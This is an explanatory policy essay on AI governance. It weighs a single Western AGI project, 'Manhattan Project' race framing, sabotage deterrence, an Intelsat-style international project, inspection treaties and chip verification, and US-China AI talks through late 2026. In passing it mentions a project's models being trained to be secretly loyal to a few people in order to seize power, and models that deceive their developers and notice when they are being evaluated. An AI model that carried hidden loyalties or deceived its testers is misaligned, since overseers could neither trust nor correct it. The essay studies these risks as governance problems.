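AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors. If a company spends three extra months testing a model, a competitor may release one first. If a government merged the companies, most of this pressure to release quickly would disappear. Having fewer projects would also reduce the chance that a careless team builds something nobody can control.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that pooling the West's chips would speed up its AI development, but the larger lead over China would let the project slow down later, when its models became dangerous. If pooling turned a six-month lead into a twelve-month one, the project could stop for nine months and still be ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly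 wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on alignment.

A single project might also be more secure, because it would have fewer separate systems to protect and could use the government's best defenses. Inspectors would have one organization to watch instead of several.

Forethought found reasons to doubt each of these benefits. Regulation could restrain companies without merging them, and competition sometimes helps safety, since rivals look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. China might respond to an American merger with one of its own, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the AI chips. Bureaucracy might use up much of the time saved by pooling. Spies would try harder to steal from a single project, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect.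 Forethought concluded that nobody can say with confidence whether a merger would intensify the race with China or make theft less likely.

The argument about the lead also assumes that whoever holds it will use it for safety. If a government creates a project to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, however far ahead they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A legislature that wanted a lead for the sake of safety would have to write the conditions for a pause into law before the project gained that lead.

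### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hammond's plan for AI safety is also named after the Manhattan Project, but he wanted it to stop the leading companies from racing each other.

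Solid evidence that superintelligence could not be controlled would count as a success for Hammond's program but a failure for the commission's, whose purpose is to acquire the technology. The director of the commission's program would therefore have a strong incentive to doubt the evidence.

The commission did not speak for the government, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) thought in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy. But the language still spread, and according to Gibbons, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Hammond had suggested Wright's department as a possible overseer of his safety venture, so the same agency could hear "Manhattan Project" used for both the race and a safety program.

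### How a safety program could turn into a competitor

A program that begins with alignment as its goal could still end up close to what the commission wanted, through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. Its researchers need frontier models to study, but companies restrict access, so the program trains its own. This costs billions of dollars a year, and the ministries most able to pay include those responsible for defense and economic growth, which expect something useful in return. As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), militaries want some of the capabilities that worry safety researchers most, such as hacking. Legislators then compare the program's models with those of private companies and China, and see a model two generations behind as a waste of money.

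Nobody has run a public alignment program on this scale, so the claim that one would join the race is a prediction. But some proposals already include steps in that direction. Hammond wanted the government to train models well beyond what companies could afford, and the European laboratory would get part of its budget because it promises competitiveness. Anthropic is a partial example from the private sector. Its founders left OpenAI with a focus on safety, and the company now trains frontier models and competes with OpenAI for customers. The Manhattan Project's purpose changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which shows that a large project can also continue after its original reason is gone.

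A charter could block some of these steps. It could forbid military clients, as CERN's convention does, and bar the program from training any model with more compute than companies have already used. The drawback of the compute limit is that the program's own models would always be slightly older, so it would have to borrow the newest ones to study them.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting models' capabilities rather than their size. An international project would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and would encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. This might keep industry's support, but Forethought is unsure whether it is technically feasible. A model that is good at programming and mathematics already has much of the skill that AI research requires.

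### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman set out to show that a race to superintelligence defeats itself even by the standards of the people who want one. They accept the assumptions behind the race and follow them to their consequences:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a rival could still threaten to retaliate.
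2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.
3. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would have good reason to steal its results, or to attack it before it finished.
4. A sudden leap is also the situation in which developers have the least time to adapt their methods of control. If they failed, they would face a system that can defeat any military, including their own.
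5. If they succeeded, the few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. A coup would become much easier, and the race would have endangered the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't have a rival project to beat. The second is that the United States keeps its project secret, which is unlikely given the data centers, electricity and supply chains involved. The third is that China has less reason to attack because it thinks it might win, but that would require a race too close to leave time for safety. This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on a comfortable lead to make time for alignment work, because such a lead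 is the most likely to provoke an attack.

A rational state might still decide to race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control and endangering humanity. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will choose the 10 percent risk. But this comparison leaves out the risk of war. If the project also carried an independent 15 percent risk of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. Holding back would then be safer, because the project's total risk of 23.5 percent would exceed the 20 percent risk from China.

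Even the 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the original Manhattan Project. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he put the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

### A dilemma about trust

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff listed first.

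| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their published table has the 2s and 0s swapped, which would make holding back the better choice in every case and contradict their description.

The payoffs show how much trust each side needs. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when

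10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals' checks on each other could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. They score being at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence only one point below a mutual race, though it is supposed to be among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the payoff for being at a rival's mercy were −50 instead of 0, the United States would have to be more than 86 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. The threshold would fall again if a mutual race were almost as bad as losing one, as they believe. Their case for modest checks therefore depends on their claim that a race would be a disaster for everyone.

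*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to stop short of building superintelligence.

### Replies to the trap

Some people reject the first assumption. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to hurry, so this reply does little to support the case for a race.

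Another reply is that a government could want AGI for ordinary economic and military strength. The commission asked for AGI, whereas the trap is about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could gain a great deal by spreading AGI through its economy, and they don't object to the United States keeping a general technological lead, but they point out that a country can get such benefits without being first. Their argument is therefore compatible with large investments in AI, but much less so with a program "dedicated to racing".

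A more serious problem is that leaders may not share Katzke and Futerman's fears. A president who is sure that his engineers can control a superintelligence may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. If the payoff for racing while the other side holds back were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and he would race whatever China did. An alignment program could help by producing evidence about how hard control is, if leaders believed it.

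The game also has only two players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programs could afford to build a frontier model today, but better methods and cheaper computing could eventually bring more of them into the race.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, take the argument about attack further. They imagine the commission's program as a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily see it. They argue that China would not wait to find out whether the Americans had gained a superweapon or lost control of one, because either outcome would threaten its survival.

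They expect rivals to respond in stages:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
- Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centers.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

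Building the project underground would not protect it. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence invites sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

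There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither seems likely to bomb the other's data centers over work that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues add that the risk of an attack would rise sharply if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage.

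The theory also has difficulty accounting for AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the largest corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim eventually to build superintelligence. If rivals disable such projects by default, they should already be targeting the companies. Covert sabotage might be hard to notice, since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, but deterrence requires the other side to know that the threat is real.

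Even a moderate risk of sabotage gives an alignment program reason to avoid looking like a bid for superintelligence. Beijing can't tell from a satellite photograph whether a data center is training a stronger model or testing an old one. Hosting foreign scientists, publishing findings and accepting a compute limit that outsiders could check would help show the difference. A top-secret program with the world's largest computer would look much like the commission's program, even if its charter limited it to alignment.

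Hendrycks and colleagues treat a CERN for AI as a less prominent version of the same bid for monopoly, and say only that policymakers have shown less interest in it. The monopoly description fits MAGIC, which would outlaw its competitors, but not the AI Safety Project, which would study borrowed models.

### Who would control a single project?

Even if no rival interfered and the project kept control of its AI, a small group would run the only Western project with the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought considers this the most important objection to merging the companies, for three reasons. There would be no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less incentive to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House than any one of several companies could be, since those companies would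 all have to deal with the same president.

In the worst case, someone could train the project's models to be secretly loyal to a few people and use them to seize power. Outside experts might catch this if they had comparable models. Forethought suggests checks such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but warns that these would be weaker than real competition. A government monopoly can change its policy without losing customers to competitors.

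Forethought very tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good. This conclusion depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the chance of misaligned AI causing a catastrophe is below 10 percent, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent, and that a single project could halve it, might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

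Leaving AI to the companies also concentrates power. In her September 2026 criticism of nuclear analogies, Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the analogy useful to the extent that it highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, and notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

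Gibbons thinks the comparison fails in other respects. A nuclear launch kills people directly, while much of the harm from an AI model comes later, when people use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a model to the public. Requiring a second signature to release a model would not control what millions of users did with it afterwards, so researchers in an alignment program would still have to study those uses.

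### Sharing ownership: the Intelsat model

Forethought has also looked for a design that would keep a single project from giving one country unchecked power. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends learning from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat's first satellite launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969.

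Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. This let it run the project from day to day, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and whether to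 release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

Since half the data centers would be in the United States, an American government might be tempted to seize the project. Leaders of all the founding countries would therefore have access to kill switches for the data centers. If it were technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. These protections are stronger than a written voting rule. But the weights must be decrypted while the model is running, so the founders would have to trust the security of data centers that the American government could surround.

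The plan would reduce the danger of one-country control by building AGI faster. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down when necessary. He admits that this would accelerate AI, and writes, "I would gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control." For an advocate of alignment research, the trade is worthwhile only if the extra control is worth more than the lost time. If the project reached AGI two years early and then paused for six months, researchers would have 18 months less than without the project.

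The race with China might also continue. MacAskill would encourage China to join later, but not as a founder, and would exclude countries from AI-related trade if they kept training frontier models. China's government might see little difference between an American project and a coalition of American allies in which the United States has most of the votes. If so, Katzke and Futerman's argument about attack would still apply.

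The hardest part of Intelsat's history to copy is the way the United States gave up its dominance. The interim agreement committed members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40 percent and took management away from the American company that had run the network. The United States had expected to lose its dominance and accepted the loss. Its allies could eventually match any power to refuse that a satellite network gave it. MacAskill's draft treaty similarly promises a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, the country with the most control over a superintelligence might no longer need its partners.

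Intelsat and an AGI project also differ in military use. Intelsat could remain mainly commercial because the armed forces built their own satellite systems. An AGI project could not keep its monopoly if defense ministries built their own AGI systems.

Forethought accepts that the stakes and military uses of AGI are greater, and doesn't claim an international project is the right approach. It shared the wider series as unfinished work that it mostly doesn't plan to continue. The most useful idea for an alignment program is probably the limited veto, which would let partners block a model's release or expansion without slowing every experiment.

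### Is there a race to join?

All of this assumes that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence, or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that they are. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has allowed some advanced Nvidia chips to be shipped to China. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite a study that traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people connected with the United States, and much of the related lobbying to the technology industry.

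Public behavior is limited evidence of what a government is doing in secret, so China may be more interested in superintelligence than it appears. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American crash program could start the race it was meant to win. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that the competition might lead to war, or that both countries might lose control of what they had built.

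Some people would rather governments worked on safety, together if possible and separately if not. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. A country that finds a good alignment method can help everyone by publishing it, though the least careful developer can still endanger them all. This is the strongest strategic argument for a national alignment program that does not build frontier models, since such a program can start without China's agreement and gives China little to fear.

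Even if a central project publishes an alignment method, a developer in a close race may ignore it if it adds a month to training or makes the model less capable. A convincing method that is easy to adopt could even speed up the race, because some companies and governments now hesitate partly because they fear losing control.

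## Would a treaty with inspections do more than a laboratory?

A laboratory can't make anyone use its methods, but a law or a treaty can. Some people who want a treaty therefore think a CERN for AI would get in the way of one. One of them, who helped draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for limits on AI, argued in 2026 that the idea is a distraction.

### The distraction argument

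The objection to a CERN for AI depends on which version its supporters have in mind. One version, a pause in frontier development and a merger of the companies, would make people safer, but the drafter doesn't expect the companies' heads to accept it. A new public laboratory would start two or three generations behind if nobody else paused. A research center without powers would leave the companies' incentives unchanged. Governments should instead agree on red lines, limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons.

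The argument for a treaty over a laboratory assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It also assumes that a catastrophe could be months or a few years away, too soon for a laboratory to produce results.

The merger has more supporters than the drafter suggests. Brundage wants one, the proposal for MAGIC would make it compulsory, and Hassabis has welcomed the idea in principle. None of them has shown how to get the companies and governments to agree, so it may still be fair to call the merger "unrealistic".

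A laboratory distracts from a treaty only if it uses up something the treaty needs. Money is unlikely to be the problem, because negotiators cost very little compared with data centers. Ministers' attention is scarcer, and a minister who has just opened a laboratory can claim to have dealt with AI. But the European Union passed its AI Act and then started RAISE, so governments can do both. A laboratory that trains frontier models could be a bigger obstacle to a treaty, because the governments that own it would have a reason to oppose strict limits on training.

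The drafter wants to set the rules before appointing inspectors, and cites nuclear weapons as one precedent. But the IAEA opened in 1957, and countries did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, so the treaty's negotiators could assign inspections to an existing agency.

### What inspectors could count

Compliance verification means checking that states or companies are keeping an agreement about AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might do this while each suspected the other of cheating. They think inspectors could begin with the chips immediately, if governments let them in, by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Tracking chips seems more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies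 can make advanced chips that inspectors could follow the chips from the factory.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. A data center would therefore keep a register of its work, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip time was too short for a banned training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors review it every 90 days. In that time the chips can supply

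10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

If a banned run would take 2 million chip-hours, inspectors have to account for about 91 percent of the site's use so that the remainder is too small for a violation. But if a country has ten such sites and can train one model across all of them, 9 percent of the total is over 19 million chip-hours, enough for nine banned runs. Inspectors would then have to account for more than 99 percent. Scher and Thiergart expect training across many sites to get easier, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

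Inspectors could confirm an entry in the register by rerunning a sample of the work at a computing facility that both countries trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only has to send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else could answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any of the company's code.

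*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. In principle, a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
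|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers might tamper with them, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's total activity with what it has declared | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
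| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Governments could start on the last three methods with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them. They also warn that inspections could expose company secrets or concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

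### What inspectors could miss

Even close monitoring of declared data centers would not reveal undeclared ones. Satellites might detect a large new building that uses a lot of electricity, but a government could instead spread smuggled chips across ordinary-looking sites. Inspectors would need reliable figures for how many chips each factory had made and sold, including chips sold before the treaty.

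A treaty can also set the wrong limit. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size, or that a model scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous skills, without anyone knowing whether the rule had made people safer. Chip counts cannot show whether a model is aligned. If a red line banned models that deceive their developers, inspectors would have the same trouble with evaluation awareness as anyone else who tests models. This is why Scher and Thiergart used training compute as a stand-in for danger. They thought an ideal agreement might require an approved safety case, but that researchers didn't yet understand AI safety well enough to specify one.

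The IAEA's experience is a better guide to how to inspect than to what to measure. AI inspectors could copy its use of round-the-clock cameras. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while a chip running a hospital's software can be switched to training a banned model within hours. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking both the number of chips and how people used them.

Inspectors also couldn't force anyone to comply. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues from the Iranian case that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report a violation, or report that they were refused entry, which the other parties could treat as a sign of a violation. Those parties then have to decide whether to impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or attack. If they haven't agreed on a response, finding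 a violation might even cause a crisis sooner.

### Should a halt come first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence before anything else, because it does not expect alignment research to succeed in time without one. If MIRI is right, a crash program that leaves AI companies free to continue would probably fail however much money it had.

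A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows what enforcing a halt might involve. Inspectors would continuously verify how the chips at declared sites were used, and a technical body would lead research on better monitoring methods. If the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

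A provision to shut down chips whose use can't be verified would let countries sign a treaty before the monitoring technology was ready, since inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a chip has power. It would also be extremely expensive. Governments would be shutting down data centers that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, including some that do nothing dangerous, because nobody could prove they were safe. Better inspection tools would let more of those chips keep running.

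Many advocates of alignment research worry that a halt only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time to solve it. A limit on training compute also gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need about 550, which would be far easier to hide. Progress would presumably slow during a halt, because researchers discover better methods partly by experimenting with large amounts of compute. Even so, the signatories would have to keep lowering the limit, which would increasingly restrict ordinary work at companies and universities.

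A halt would hinder some alignment research too. Researchers could study existing models and develop theory, but they couldn't test a new training method on a more capable model without an exemption. Whoever granted exemptions would have to decide which projects were really about safety, and that is difficult for methods like RLHF.

MIRI's argument and the worry about delay are compatible. A halt gives researchers more time, and a research program gives governments some prospect of ending the halt safely. They conflict mainly over whether politicians should pursue the halt or the research program first if they can manage only one. A halt is worth more if AGI is close, because a research program started now would have too few experienced people to finish in time. But a government can start a research program alone this year, while a halt needs at least the United States and China.

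### An inspectorate and a laboratory together

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, used a $15,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to design the inspection agency and single training facility that the institute described in 2024. He calls the agency the International AI Agency and the facility a CERN for AI, and each would depend on the other.

The inspectorate would keep everyone else from running large training projects, so the laboratory would not have to race. The laboratory would also make inspection easier. With all frontier training in one place, any large run elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a particular company's run was acceptable. Countries would also have more reason to accept inspections if they got access to the laboratory's models. MAGIC would similarly combine a ban with a monopoly, but it lacks Belfield's clear separation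 between the people who build the models and the people who check them.

Keeping the inspectors separate from the laboratory would partly make up for its lack of competitors. The laboratory's managers, for example, could not decide alone who received the models. But the inspectors would still need enough technical skill to disagree with the laboratory's staff, and it is hard to see where they would get it after a few years in which nobody else in the world had trained frontier models.

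Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, extended the plan to four institutions. National regulators would come first, with powers such as approving risky projects in advance and requiring reports on data center use. The international agency would monitor those regulators and bring their rules closer together. An equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would reinforce this system. The joint developer would be a partnership between American-led allies and private companies.

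The national regulators are the most practical addition, because countries can create them without waiting for a treaty, and inspectors could later rely on their records. The allied partnership is less ambitious than a worldwide laboratory and would be easier to start, but if China is outside it, China would be accepting inspections that protected a rival's lead. Chip import limits could pressure most countries to join, though they would give China another reason to build its own chip industry.

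### The pacing letter and the shortage of inspection tools

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They believed the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter leaves the decision to use those tools to slow development for later.

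The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims and found evidence that AI research is quickly becoming more automated, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It proposed that governments set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move people and compute into safety work or practical uses of existing AI. An agreement like this could give alignment researchers compute that a new laboratory would otherwise have to buy.

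Tim Fist and Saif Khan are not convinced that pacing AI development would be worth the drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on which they were lead authors, they worry that governments would regulate badly, and they limit their proposals to measures that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

The report expresses much more confidence that somebody should develop inspection tools. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them, a tenth of the number Byrd counted in all of AI safety in 2024. The Institute for Progress warns that without better tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because inspectors couldn't tell dangerous work from the rest.

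It recommends a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The consortium would fund technical teams, give them hardware to experiment on and help build a data center whose work outsiders could verify. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The Pentagon's research agency would run a separate program, as it did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests.

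The consortium would also hold a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

A contest to hide training runs from inspectors gives fast, clear feedback, which research on aligning superintelligence lacks. Engineers can see whether each run fooled the inspectors and learn what to fix from the tricks that worked. Building inspection tools also divides into separate tasks, such as developing sensors, secure chips and methods for rerunning computations. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. By Levin and Maas's criteria, inspection tools are therefore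 much closer than alignment to being ready for a mission program.

The distraction argument rests on a false choice between research and enforcement, because a treaty with narrow, checkable limits needs a lot of research first. Much of that research is hardware engineering, though, which an alignment laboratory might not do unless asked. Political will may still be scarcer than research, as the argument holds.

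### How much political will was there by December 2026?

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in California in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and wanted to discuss American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

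The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. This changed in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both governments. Research might therefore help a treaty by producing evidence of danger, which can create political will. In this case, though, the evidence came from a company's own model, and it led the two governments toward an emergency channel rather than limits on AI.

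Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel at their September summit. The American side expected the first round of talks in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China said it wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

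An incident channel does not limit anyone's AI development, and even that takes work to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship allowed.

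Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that Trump told a regional summit in the same city that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it. If he holds to that position, he will not sign a treaty with inspections.

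The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to draft guidelines with China and prepare ways to verify an agreement. These steps are much less demanding than a treaty, so they might survive Trump's opposition. But the institute also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would irritate the Chinese officials whose help the dialogue depends on. The controls would, though, concentrate the world's AI chips in fewer countries, so inspectors would have fewer governments to persuade.

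At home, the US government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A related task force at the Justice Department will coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse. It will also advise on how to promote AI "without burdensome regulation", in the words of its founding memorandum (National Law Review, 2026, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

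On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. By the same date they are to announce how they will monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't get into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

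These auditors will work for the companies they audit, and China has no way to rely on their findings. They could still help a later inspectorate by keeping consistent records of training runs, accidents and chip use. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A law requiring the companies to report serious incidents to the government would also provide the American half of what Triolo says the channel with China needs.
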